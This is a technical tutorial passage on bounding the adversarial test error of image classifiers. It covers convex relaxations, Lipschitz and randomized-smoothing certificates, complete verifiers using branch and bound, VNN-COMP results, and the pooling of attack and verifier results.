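Since P has an entry for every pair of units, the relaxation keeps some information about which values occur together, which can tighten the bound. According to a review by appliedAI, a German AI institute, the linear program's bound on how far the output can move grows like md for random networks with one hidden layer of m units and d inputs, while the semidefinite bound grows like m√d + d√m. When m equals d, these rates are d² and d^1.5. Raghunathan and colleagues also obtained meaningful guarantees for three networks trained without using their semidefinite relaxation. But neither relaxation is always tighter. Salman and colleagues note that the triangle relaxation is tighter when a layer has only one unit.

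The method's main drawback is how much time and memory it needs. With standard solvers, time grows with the sixth power of the number of units and memory with the fourth, so doubling the number of units makes the method take 64 times as long. This limits it to a few thousand units at most. According to appliedAI, a later solver that uses forward and backward passes raised the limit to about 20,000 units, with memory that grows only linearly.

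### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 researchers had proposed many fast verifiers, each somewhat tighter than the last. Salman and colleagues asked how much tighter such verifiers could get. They described a general class of verifiers that replace each nonlinear step in the network with a convex set, without considering other units in the same layer. The class includes IBP, Fast-Lin, CROWN and Wong and Kolter's dual bound, as well as methods that take the dual of the original problem without relaxing it first. Salman and colleagues proved that for ReLU and most other common activations, these last methods give the same bound as the best relaxation in the class, although they might seem tighter.

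For ReLU networks, the best relaxation in the class is the triangle with the best possible l and u for every unit, so no verifier in the class can give a higher bound on the margin. This limit also applies to α-CROWN, because it still relaxes each ReLU separately. α-CROWN can give a higher bound than a linear program with poor values of l and u, but not than one with the best values.

Computing this limit for one test image requires solving two linear programs for every hidden unit and one for every wrong class. Salman and colleagues ran these programs on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes, using more than 22 processor-years in total. The table shows some of the results for small MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each. The exact solver was limited to one hour per problem, and where it ran out of time, the table gives the range of values still possible.

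| How the network was trained | ε | PGD's lower bound | Exact solver | Upper bound, best relaxation in the class | Upper bound, Wong and Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On PGD images | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Against Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Against Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.4 | 81.85% | 83.17% | 83.62% | 87.89% |

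For the network trained on PGD images, the best relaxation lowered the upper bound by about 10 percentage points, but that bound was still almost 46 points above PGD's lower bound. The exact solver proved that adversarial test error is at most 34.37 percent, so at least 27 of the 46 points come from the relaxation, and PGD could account only for the rest.

A second experiment bounded the distance to the nearest error for ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. PGD gives an upper bound, because the nearest error can't be further away than one PGD has found, and a verifier gives a lower bound. On MNIST, for networks trained normally or on PGD images, PGD's bound was 1.5 to 5 times the verifier's, even with the best relaxation. On CIFAR-10 the factor was between 1.5 and 2. Ten images is a small sample, but the pattern held across network sizes and training methods, and for networks with random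 weights.

Salman and colleagues call this limit a *convex relaxation barrier*. A verifier can overcome it by relaxing several ReLUs jointly, but not by finding a better way to relax each one separately. In the two-pixel network, for example, b − a = −½s₂ − 0.3, which is never more than 0.2. A ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so the second ReLU's output is at most 0.2 higher than the first one's. Adding this inequality, which involves both units, raises the bound on the margin from 0.1 to 0.5, the exact answer.

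*Beta-CROWN* (2021) lists three later verifiers, kPoly, OptC2V and PRIMA, that use joint relaxations of this kind, and counts them among the strongest that don't split the problem into cases. Choosing which units to combine is difficult because a layer of 100 ReLUs has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and each group adds constraints. The semidefinite relaxation considers all pairs at once, so it falls outside the class and requires a lot of computation. Splitting unstable ReLUs into their on and off cases also avoids the barrier, but the computation required can grow exponentially.

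### Training a network against the verifier's bound

The best relaxation comes much closer to the exact error in the last two rows of the table, where the network was trained against Wong and Kolter's bound. It is within 3 percentage points at ε = 0.1 and within half a point at ε = 0.4. The verifier is the same as in the other rows, and only the network has changed.

A verifier's bound equals the true lowest margin minus some slack from the relaxation. Training to raise the bound can make the network more robust or reduce the slack, and gradient descent does both. Slack disappears, for instance, when a ReLU becomes stable. With IBP it also disappears when all the routes from a pixel to the margin have effects of the same sign, since |W₂W₁| then equals |W₂||W₁|. Training on PGD images does not push the network toward either property.

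Gowal and colleagues used IBP, the loosest of these bounds, in this way. At each step they take the worst-case scores IBP allows, with the correct class at the bottom of its range and every other class at the top, and compute the cross-entropy loss from them. They mix this with the ordinary loss and raise ε gradually from zero, because training is unstable if it starts at the full radius. For a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for Wong and Kolter's method.

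Training can make the bound surprisingly tight. Gowal and colleagues compared IBP's upper bound on the error with the bound from a nearly exact solver on the same networks. On MNIST, the two differed by less than 0.7 percentage points at all four radii tested. On CIFAR-10, they differed by about half a point at ε = 8/255 but by 5.9 points at ε = 2/255, so training does not always make the bound tight.

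A tight bound can still be high. The network in the last row of the table gets 68 percent of unchanged digits wrong, and the verifier's bound is tight around an error of 83 percent. Reducing slack restricts what the network can compute, which usually lowers its accuracy on unchanged inputs. The benefit may also be limited to one verifier. Gowal and colleagues cite several earlier papers in which a network trained against one method's bound was easy to verify only with that method, so they used a separate solver for their comparisons.

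### Lipschitz certificates

The verifiers so far compute a new bound for each image and radius. A Lipschitz certificate uses one number for the whole network, its Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the scores can change. If an image moves by a Euclidean distance d, the vector of scores F moves by at most Ld. The margin is a difference of two scores, so it can fall by at most √2·Ld. The network's answer therefore cannot change within the radius

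$$R(x) = \frac{m(x,y)}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

and computing R takes a single run of the network once L is known. The certificate is deterministic and concerns the network itself. The share of test images with R of at most ε is an upper bound on adversarial test error for an ℓ2 ball.

Finding a small valid L is hard. Multiplying the layers' constants always gives a valid L, and a linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch any vector. But this calculation treats every layer as stretching the same change as much as it can. With ten layers that each stretch by up to 3, the product is 59,049, and a margin of 1.5 yields a radius of 0.00002.

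Brau and colleagues describe how to avoid this by designing the network so that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, for example by using weight matrices that only rotate or reflect. L is then at most 1 from the start, and training can concentrate on large margins. A large margin alone does not indicate robustness, as their comparison of two networks on one CIFAR-10 image shows. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. The network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

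Most of these certificates use Euclidean distance, and converting them to the ℓ∞ ball gives a much smaller radius. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image changes by ε, the image moves a Euclidean distance of √3072·ε, or about 55ε. A Euclidean radius of 0.24 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 1.1/255. The standard attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant if their inputs are unbounded. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

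### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, however large, but it certifies a different one. Given a base classifier f, the smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs f, and returns the class that f would choose most often over all possible noise. Moving the image slightly hardly changes the distribution of noisy images, so it hardly changes the vote. If p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most common answers, then g's answer cannot change within the Euclidean radius

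$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Brau and colleagues show that this is also a Lipschitz certificate. After the transformation Φ⁻¹, each class's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever f is. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.32.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so it is estimated by running f on many noisy copies of the image. The certificate then holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Suppose f gives the same answer on all 100,000 copies. At 99.9 percent confidence, this shows only that p_A is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 0.95 for σ = 0.25. Certifying 10,000 test images at this level could produce around ten false certificates. To be 99.9 percent confident in all of them together, each image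 needs a failure probability of at most one in ten million. This stricter requirement reduces the largest possible radius only slightly, from 0.95 to about 0.90.

Smoothing certificates give an upper bound on the adversarial test error of g. They don't apply to f on its own, which may have adversarial examples very close to a certified image. Using the guarantee in practice requires deploying g, running f many times for every prediction, and accepting a small chance that the sampled vote differs from g's true answer.

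## When can the exact value be found?

We know a network's exact adversarial test error once every test image has either an adversarial example or a certificate. A complete verifier produces one or the other for any image, given enough time. The time it needs depends mostly on how many ReLUs are unstable and how quickly it can rule out combinations of their on and off settings.

### One binary variable per unstable ReLU

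A complete verifier has to exclude the impossible ReLU outputs that a relaxation allows. Tjeng and colleagues do this with a mixed-integer linear program, which is a set of linear equations and inequalities where some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable ReLU with output z and an input h between l and u, they add a variable q that must be 0 or 1:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge h, \qquad z \le u\,q, \qquad z \le h - l\,(1-q), \qquad q \in \{0,1\}$$

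If q = 0, the third condition becomes z ≤ 0, so z is 0, and the second then requires h ≤ 0. The fourth becomes z ≤ h − l, which always holds because h is never below l. If q = 1, the fourth condition becomes z ≤ h, so z equals h, and the first then requires h ≥ 0. The third becomes z ≤ u, which also holds anyway. The solutions are therefore exactly the points on the ReLU's graph. Stable ReLUs don't need the binary variable q.

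If q could be any number from 0 to 1, a suitable q would exist exactly when z ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l), which is the top edge of the triangle relaxation. The exact problem differs from the triangle relaxation only in requiring q to be 0 or 1.

The rest of the network is easy to add. Linear layers become equations, the perturbation set becomes an upper and a lower limit for each pixel, and a final condition requires some wrong class to score higher than the correct one. If a solver finds a solution, the pixel values in that solution are an adversarial example. If the solver proves that none exists, the image is robust.

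### Branch and bound

Solvers for mixed-integer programs and specialised verifiers both search for an answer with branch and bound:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin using a relaxation. If it is positive, the image is robust.
2. Otherwise, choose an unstable ReLU and split the problem into two cases, one where its input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. The ReLU is linear in each case and no longer needs a relaxation.
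3. Bound the margin in each case. Close the cases with a positive bound and split the others again, on another ReLU.
4. Stop when every case is closed, which proves the image robust, or when the search finds an image that the network misclassifies.

Every image in the perturbation set falls into at least one case, so if the lower bound on the margin is positive in every case, no image in the set is misclassified. The search must end, because a case with no unstable ReLUs left is a linear program that gives the exact lowest margin for that case. There can be as many of these cases as there are on/off patterns, so the method is practical only if it settles most cases before fixing all their unstable ReLUs.

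The two-pixel network from the previous section shows how this works, if we lower its constant from 0.7 to 0.5:

$$m = 0.5 + \max(0,a) - \max(0,b), \qquad a = s_1 + \tfrac12 s_2 + 0.3, \qquad b = s_1$$

The lowest margin is now 0.3, so the image is robust, but the triangle relaxation gives a bound of −0.1. Suppose the verifier splits the second ReLU. If s₁ ≤ 0, this ReLU outputs 0 and the margin is at least 0.5. If s₁ ≥ 0, it outputs s₁, and the relaxation gives a bound of 0.3. Both bounds are positive, so one split is enough to prove that the image is robust.

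If the verifier splits the first ReLU instead, the bound is still −0.1 in both cases, and each needs another split. The choice of ReLU also affects the number of branches in large networks. *Beta-CROWN* compares two rules for choosing the ReLU on a CIFAR-10 network. A rule that estimates how much each split would raise the bound averaged about 510,000 branches per problem. A rule that also computes the actual bounds for the most promising candidates averaged about 208,000.

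### Closing cases sooner

CROWN bounds each case quickly, but on its own it does not use the condition that defines the case. Suppose the verifier has split the first ReLU and is bounding the case a ≤ 0. The first ReLU outputs 0, and CROWN's upper line for the second gives m ≥ −½s₁. The lowest value of −½s₁ is −0.5, at s₁ = 1. But a ≥ 0.8 when s₁ = 1, so no image in this case has s₁ = 1.

The method β-CROWN includes the condition by using a multiplier β ≥ 0. Because a is never positive in this case, adding βa to the right-hand side can't make the bound too high:

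$$m \;\ge\; -\tfrac12 s_1 + \beta\big(s_1 + \tfrac12 s_2 + 0.3\big)$$

With β = ½ the s₁ terms cancel and the lowest value is −0.1, the same as a linear program would give. The verifier optimises the multipliers and the α-CROWN slopes together by gradient ascent, and every choice gives a valid bound. The multipliers also make the search complete. No image can satisfy certain combinations of on and off settings, but plain CROWN can't detect this. With β-CROWN the bound for such a combination can grow without limit, so the verifier can rule that case out.

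A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra inequality that every exact solution satisfies but some solutions of the relaxation do not. The cut given in the previous section for the two-pixel network requires the second ReLU's output to be at most 0.2 higher than the first's. Adding it raises the bound from −0.1 to 0.3 before any split.

*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended β-CROWN to handle any cut, including cuts that involve several layers or the binary variables. The cuts come from an ordinary mixed-integer solver with its branching turned off. The solver runs on the CPU while branch and bound runs on the GPU, and branch and bound uses new cuts as they arrive. The table shows the paper's comparison on one CIFAR-10 network and 100 problems, each consisting of an image, a radius and one wrong class. The average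 times count an unsolved problem as one hour.

| Method | Average time | Average branches | Unsolved after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPplanet, an early mixed-integer verifier | 2,850 s | not given | 68% |
| Xu and colleagues' verifier, without split conditions | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |
| β-CROWN with cuts | 4 s | 2,581 | 0% |

Some of the improvement over MIPplanet comes from graphics cards. The last two rows share the same code, though, and the cuts reduced the number of branches about 80-fold.

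These verifiers usually compute the range of each ReLU's input once, before the first split, because repeating the computation for every case would take too long. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to update the ranges with little computation. In the case a ≤ 0 above, s₁ can be at most −0.3 − ½s₂, which is never more than 0.2. The verifier can therefore clip the range of s₁ from [−1, 1] to [−1, 0.2]. This makes the second ReLU's triangle smaller and raises the bound for this case from −0.1 to 0.3, so the case needs no further split.

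For a single condition, a short formula gives the new limits of every pixel. The verifier then re-evaluates the linear bounds it has stored for each unit. In an example from Zhou and colleagues with about 6,200 hidden units, this takes 0.3 seconds per case, while recomputing the bounds takes 10 seconds. The method can also clip away parts of the perturbation set where the margin's lower bound is already positive. A slower variant applies the conditions directly to each unit instead of only shrinking the box of pixels. On some benchmarks, clipping reduced the number of cases by up to 96 percent.

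### The first exact measurements

Tjeng and colleagues were the first to determine the exact adversarial test error of an MNIST classifier. Their main results are for four small convolutional networks, each with 4,804 ReLUs. Each network was trained against Wong and Kolter's certified bound at a different radius and tested at that radius on all 10,000 test images.

| ε | Unchanged images | PGD | Exact error | Earlier certified bound | PGD too low by | Certified bound too high by |
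|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | **4.38%** | 5.82% | 0.27 | 1.44 |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | **10.68%** | 17.50% | 1.14 | 6.82 |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | **25.79%** | 35.03% | 3.09 | 9.24 |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | **48.98%** | 62.49% | 9.76 | 13.51 |

Both bounds move further from the exact error as the radius grows. The certified bound is further away in every row, but the PGD bound's gap grows faster. From ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.4, PGD's shortfall grows by a factor of 36, and the certified bound's excess grows by a factor of about nine.

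PGD misses an even larger share if we exclude the images that the networks misclassify without any change, since finding those requires no attack. At ε = 0.1, this leaves 249 images with an adversarial example, and PGD missed 27 of them, or 11 percent. At ε = 0.4, it missed 976 of 2,285, or 43 percent.

Each row is a different network, so the table can't separate the effect of a larger radius from the effect of training for a larger radius. PGD's shortfall also depends on the attack's settings. For a larger network at ε = 0.3, Tjeng and colleagues' PGD found errors on 19.70 percent of images, while Lee and Chandrakasan's PGD found errors on 21.04 percent for what appears to be the same network.

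The misses were mostly images whose nearest error was almost ε away. Tjeng and colleagues grouped vulnerable images by the exact distance to their nearest adversarial example, then ran PGD once on each from a random starting point. PGD nearly always succeeded when the distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε. Their explanation is that when the nearest error is close to the original image, a large part of the perturbation set is likely to lead PGD to an error, but when it is near the edge of the set, that part may be tiny. They also point out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have its nearest errors just inside the radius, so that it looks robust to PGD.

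### What determines the cost?

On eight processor cores, the full test set took about ten hours for the ε = 0.1 network in the first row, or 3.5 seconds per image. Another network with the same architecture took 136 seconds per image. It was trained on PGD images with a penalty on large weights, while the first was trained against a certified bound. The table compares these two with some other networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested. A range in the last column means that some images were still undecided when time ran out.

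| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Seconds per image | Adversarial test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 | 4.38% |
| MNIST, same architecture, PGD images | 4,804 | 546 | 136 | 4.21–7.21% |
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46 | 2.73–2.74% |
| MNIST, two layers of 200 units, PGD images | 400 | 55 | 3.7 | 9.74% |
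| MNIST, one layer of 500 units, semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 312 | 14.36–30.81% |
| CIFAR-10, residual network, certified bound | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 | 77.29–77.60% |

The MNIST rows use ε = 0.1 and the CIFAR-10 row uses 8/255. The total number of ReLUs is a poor predictor of running time, since the network with 500 was the slowest and the one with 107,496 was among the faster ones. The number of unstable ReLUs is a better predictor and accounts for much of the difference between the first two rows.

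The running time still grows far more slowly than the worst case. The second network has 425 more unstable ReLUs than the first, which could multiply the number of on/off patterns by a 128-digit number, but the solver took only 39 times as long. For the first network, it settled over 95 percent of the images without splitting on any binary variable. Even for the second, the median number of branches was zero, though the average was 750 because a few images required tens of thousands.

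The number of wrong classes the verifier must consider also matters. It can drop a class if it can prove with little computation that some other class always scores higher. This eliminated an average of 6.6 classes per image for the first network, 3.1 for the second, and none for the slow network with 500 ReLUs. For the CIFAR-10 network it eliminated 6.9, which helps explain how the solver handled so many unstable ReLUs. This network also misclassifies 73 percent of unchanged images, which probably helped because those images need no search.

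The ranges l and u also have a large effect on the running time, because loose ranges make stable ReLUs look unstable. Tjeng and colleagues first compute the ranges by interval arithmetic, then use a slower linear program only for ReLUs that might still turn out to be stable. When they computed the ranges over all valid images instead of only the perturbation set, the average time for the first network rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds. When they also replaced l and u in the encoding with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and u, the average was over an hour.

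Training affects the number of unstable ReLUs, but only up to the radius used in training. In the first network, trained for ε = 0.1, the number of ReLUs that the verifier couldn't prove stable rose abruptly once the radius passed 0.102.

Simplifying a network after training can also make it easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues took the network with 500 ReLUs and set the smallest 80 percent of its first-layer weights and 25 percent of its second-layer weights to zero. Ordinary test error rose only from 4.18 to 4.22 percent, while the share of images on which the verifier ran out of time fell from 16 to 3 percent. The upper bound on adversarial test error fell from 30.81 to 18.26 percent. The lower bound rose slightly, from 14.36 to 15.03 percent, so most of the drop in the upper bound came from the verifier finishing more often.

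### Time limits

A complete verifier with a time limit may leave some images undecided. It then gives only a lower and an upper bound, like an attack combined with an incomplete verifier. Tjeng and colleagues allowed 20 minutes of solving per image. Within this limit, the commercial solver Gurobi found the exact error of their first network, 4.38 percent. The free solver GLPK ran out of time on nearly 4 percent of images, leaving a range of 3.50 to 7.30 percent. PGD and Wong and Kolter's verifier gave tighter bounds at both ends for this network, with less computation.

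A longer time limit lets the verifier settle more images, but the benefit can shrink quickly. If every open case must be split again, each level of the search takes about twice as long as the one before, so doubling the time limit may add only one level.

If a complete verifier is stopped early, the lowest bound among all the cases is still a valid bound on the margin. An interrupted complete verifier can therefore do better than one designed to be incomplete. In *Beta-CROWN*, the interrupted search certified 70.5 percent of 200 test images for an MNIST network trained on adversarial images, in an average of 21 seconds each. A semidefinite verifier certified 43.4 percent and took more than 20 hours per image. At most 76.5 percent of the images could be robust, because the network misclassified the rest, either before any attack or under PGD.

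### Verifiers in 2026

The main comparison of verifiers is an annual competition, VNN-COMP, in which the organisers run every tool on hardware of similar cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for July 2026. The main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 problems. A tool earns ten points for each problem it solves within the time limit and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

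| Tool | Score, out of 2,400 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the methods described above, including β-CROWN and cuts. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN had also won the year before, when NeuralSAT came second. Clip-and-Verify was new in that year's version of the verifier.

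A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a newcomer, in two months by having Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, write the code. It uses many of the same techniques as the winner, including optimised ReLU slopes, mixed-integer programs, and branch and bound on a graphics card. Its result shows that AI can now build a verifier close to the best available, at least from published techniques.

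SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, runs PGD and then CROWN and α-CROWN, without the case splitting used in branch and bound. It solved 1,551 problems, about half as many as the winner. This gives some idea of how much branch and bound contributes, although SuperSimple also took part in fewer benchmarks.

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 input values. In its 18 problems, the number of pixels that may change ranges from one to all of them, so the network's size alone is a poor guide to their difficulty. Other benchmarks used residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. There were also vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers, tested on CIFAR-10 images with ε = 1/255, an eighth of the usual radius.

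Solving 94 percent of the competition's problems doesn't mean settling 94 percent of a test set, because many of the problems aren't about image classifiers and the designers of several benchmarks removed images that were too easy. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, given 1,000 seconds per image, left between 1 and 14 percent of test images undecided on six recent networks trained to be certifiable.

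Verifiers can also differ in which images they solve, which a ranking doesn't show. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested complete verifiers with their default settings on networks from earlier research, at a radius of 0.012. At least one of three verifiers that run on graphics cards solved 2,308 of 2,500 problems for MNIST ReLU networks, but only 948 were solved by all three. Running other verifiers on the images that the first one leaves undecided can therefore bring the result closer to the exact error.

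## How are the two bounds combined?

Attacks and verifiers together sort a test set into broken images, certified images, and undecided images, which neither method has settled. The adversarial test error is at least the share of broken images and at most the combined share of broken and undecided images.

### The bracket

As before, let bᵢ be 1 if an attack has broken image i and 0 if not, and let cᵢ be 1 if a sound verifier has certified it and 0 if not. Write tᵢ for the truth, which is 1 if some allowed change makes the network wrong and 0 if none does. Then

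$$b_i \;\le\; t_i \;\le\; 1 - c_i$$

The left inequality could fail only if bᵢ were 1 and tᵢ were 0. But if the attack succeeded, it found an allowed change that makes the network wrong, so tᵢ is 1. The right inequality could fail only if the verifier had certified an image that is not robust, and a sound verifier never does that. Averaging over all n images gives the bracket:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i \;\le\; \mathrm{AdvErr}(\varepsilon) \;\le\; 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

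The bracket's width is the average of 1 − bᵢ − cᵢ over the test images. No image can be both broken and certified, so this term is 1 for an undecided image and 0 for any other, and the width is the fraction of images that are undecided. If attacks break 1,500 of 10,000 images and a verifier certifies 8,000, the bracket runs from 15 to 20 percent, and the 500 undecided images account for the 5-point width. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) states the same bracket in terms of robust accuracy.

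For the given network, test set and radius, the true adversarial test error is certain to lie between the two bounds, unlike with a confidence interval. It is no more likely to be in the middle than at either end.

The attack can search a smaller perturbation set than the one in the definition, and the verifier can cover a larger one. For example, a verifier can ignore the rule that pixels must stay between 0 and 1, because a certificate for the whole cube also covers the valid images in it.

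Both methods should run on the same test images. If a slow verifier runs on only 200 of 10,000 images, cᵢ is 0 for the other 9,800, and the upper bound is at least 98 percent. Reporting a bracket for those 200 images alone is more informative.

### Five inputs, worked in full

A network with a single input x is small enough to work through by hand. Its margin is

$$m(x) = -0.8 + 2\max(0,x) - 3\max(0,x-1) + 2\max(0,x-2)$$

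and the adversary may move x by up to ε = 1 in either direction. The margin is −0.8 for every x up to 0. It rises to 1.2 at x = 1, falls to 0.2 at x = 2, and then rises again with a slope of 1. The network is wrong only where x is at most 0.4, so an input fails exactly when it is at most 1.4.

The test set consists of the inputs 0.9, 1.2, 1.6, 3 and 10, which the network classifies correctly when they are unchanged. An allowed perturbation can make the network misclassify the first two but not the other three, so the adversarial test error is 40 percent. The table shows what each method finds without being given this information. PGD starts at the unchanged input and takes small steps.

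| Input | Allowed range | Lowest margin PGD finds | Exact lowest margin | Triangle bound | IBP bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.1 to 1.9 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.935 | −3.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 to 2.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −4.0 |
| 1.6 | 0.6 to 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.16 | −4.4 |
| 3 | 2 to 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −5.8 |
| 10 | 9 to 11 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 1.2 |

PGD finds an error for the input 0.9 by moving left. At 1.2 the margin falls towards the right, so PGD moves right and stalls near x = 2, where the margin is still 0.2. It misses the errors to the left, between x = 0.2 and x = 0.4. PGD therefore breaks only one of the five inputs, which gives a lower bound of 20 percent.

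Interval bound propagation (IBP) certifies only the input 10. The three ReLU outputs there lie in [9, 11], [8, 10] and [7, 9], so the margin is at least −0.8 + 18 − 30 + 14 = 1.2. At the input 3, the same calculation gives a lower bound of −0.8 + 4 − 9 + 0 = −5.8, because IBP combines the first ReLU's output at x = 2 with the second's at x = 4. With one certificate, the upper bound is 80 percent and the bracket is [20%, 80%].

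The triangle relaxation also certifies the input x = 3. All three ReLUs are on throughout the perturbation range around it, so there is nothing to relax, and the margin is x − 1.8. Certifying this input shrinks the bracket to [20%, 60%].

At 1.6 the second and third ReLUs are unstable. The second one's input runs from −0.4 to 1.6, so the triangle allows it to output up to 0.8(x − 0.6), and the bound becomes

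$$m(x) \;\ge\; 0.64 - 0.4x + 2\max(0,x-2)$$

The right-hand side is lowest at x = 2, where it is −0.16, so the relaxation narrowly fails to certify the input. Splitting the second ReLU into its two cases gives tighter bounds. If x is at most 1, the ReLU is off and the margin is at least 0.4. If x is at least 1, the ReLU outputs exactly x − 1 and the margin is at least 0.2. Both lower bounds are positive, so 1.6 is robust and the bracket is [20%, 40%].

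Only 1.2 is still undecided, and random restarts can settle it. Each restart begins at a point chosen uniformly between 0.2 and 2.2. PGD moves left to an error if that point is below 1, and right to the dip at x = 2 if it is above 1. One restart succeeds with probability 0.8/2 = 0.4, so ten restarts all miss with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Once a restart succeeds, the lower bound rises to 40 percent and meets the upper bound, so the exact error is 40 percent.

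The failed certificate for 1.2 can be used to find an adversarial example. The triangle bound reaches its minimum of −0.4 at x = 0.2, and running the network there also gives a margin of −0.4, so x = 0.2 is an adversarial example. The same method doesn't find one for 1.6, where the relaxation has its minimum at x = 2 but the network's actual margin there is 0.2.

After the first round, 1.6 and 1.2 were both undecided, with the same lowest margin from PGD and a negative bound from IBP. Evaluators couldn't tell from these results that no number of restarts would break 1.6, or that no sound verifier could certify 1.2. In practice, they therefore have to try both attacks and verifiers on every undecided image.

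### Pooling attacks and verifiers

With several attacks and several verifiers, an image counts as broken if any attack broke it, and as certified if any verifier certified it. Adding a method can change bᵢ or cᵢ from 0 to 1 but never back, so it can raise the lower bound or reduce the upper bound, but never loosen either. The combined upper bound relies on every verifier being sound, because a single false certificate could make it too low.

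Evaluators need to pool the results for each image rather than use only the best overall percentage. Maleki and colleagues give an example from a small MNIST network at ε = 0.25. Wong and Kolter's bound certified 14 percent of the images, and a semidefinite program certified 22 percent. The semidefinite program alone gives an upper bound of 78 percent on adversarial test error. Together, the two methods certified 36 percent of the images, which lowers the upper bound to 64 percent.

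In that example the two verifiers certified no images in common, which is odd, because a tighter bound should also certify the images that a looser one does. Maleki and colleagues explain that the semidefinite solver often failed to converge. The sample was also small, probably about 50 images, since all the certified percentages in their comparison are even numbers.

A larger case is the slow network with 500 ReLUs from the previous section, for which Tjeng and colleagues could only narrow the adversarial test error to between 14.36 and 30.81 percent. An older verifier, which used the bound the network was trained against, gave a worse upper bound of 34.77 percent, but it certified 372 test images on which the newer verifier ran out of time. Counting every image that either verifier certified lowers the upper bound by 3.72 points, to 27.09 percent.

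Pooling existing results requires no further verifier runs. But if the verifiers have to share a fixed amount of computing time, each gets less and may settle fewer images. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) tested whether sharing is still worthwhile by giving either one verifier an hour of processor time per problem or two verifiers half an hour each. Each data set had 2,500 problems, and the radius was 0.012.

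| Data set | Best verifier alone | Second verifier alone | Both, sharing the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 915 | 841 | 963 |
| MNIST | 1,799 | 1,754 | 1,817 |

Sharing helped slightly on both data sets. On CIFAR-10, nearly all the problems that verifiers solved ended with an adversarial example, so most of the gain probably raises the lower bound. On MNIST, most ended with a proof, which lowers the upper bound.

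Some of this benefit comes from differences in what the software supports rather than from the algorithms. One of the CIFAR-10 verifiers, Neurify, accepts only certain image formats, and many of the CIFAR-10 failures occurred because the tools didn't support the network's structure. An evaluator still gains from a second tool that can load a network the first one can't.

A weaker verifier can add more to a pool than the strongest one. König and colleagues also ran three verifiers on graphics cards. On MNIST, β-CROWN solved the most problems, 2,247, but nearly all of them were also solved by at least one of the other two. BaDNB solved only 1,188, but it accounted for 31 percent of the problems that exactly one verifier solved.

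### The usual order of work

Most evaluations run the cheap methods first and pass on only the images that are still undecided:

1. Run the network on the unchanged images. Any mistake counts as broken, with a change of zero.
2. Attack the rest, for example with PGD and several restarts.
3. Run a cheap incomplete verifier, such as IBP or CROWN, on the images that survive.
4. Run a complete verifier with a time limit on whatever remains.

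The order in which the methods run affects the amount of computation but not the final bounds, provided that each method would give the same result on an image whenever it ran. No image can be both broken by an attack and certified by a verifier, so skipping the remaining methods once an image is settled doesn't change either bound.

If stage j takes an average time Tⱼ per image, and a fraction rⱼ of the images is still undecided when it starts, the average time per test image is

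$$r_1T_1 + r_2T_2 + r_3T_3 + r_4T_4$$

Adding a fast stage is worthwhile if it takes less time than it saves later. For example, if it settles a fifth of the images it receives, it should take less than a fifth as long per image as the next stage, assuming the images it settles are of average difficulty for that next stage.

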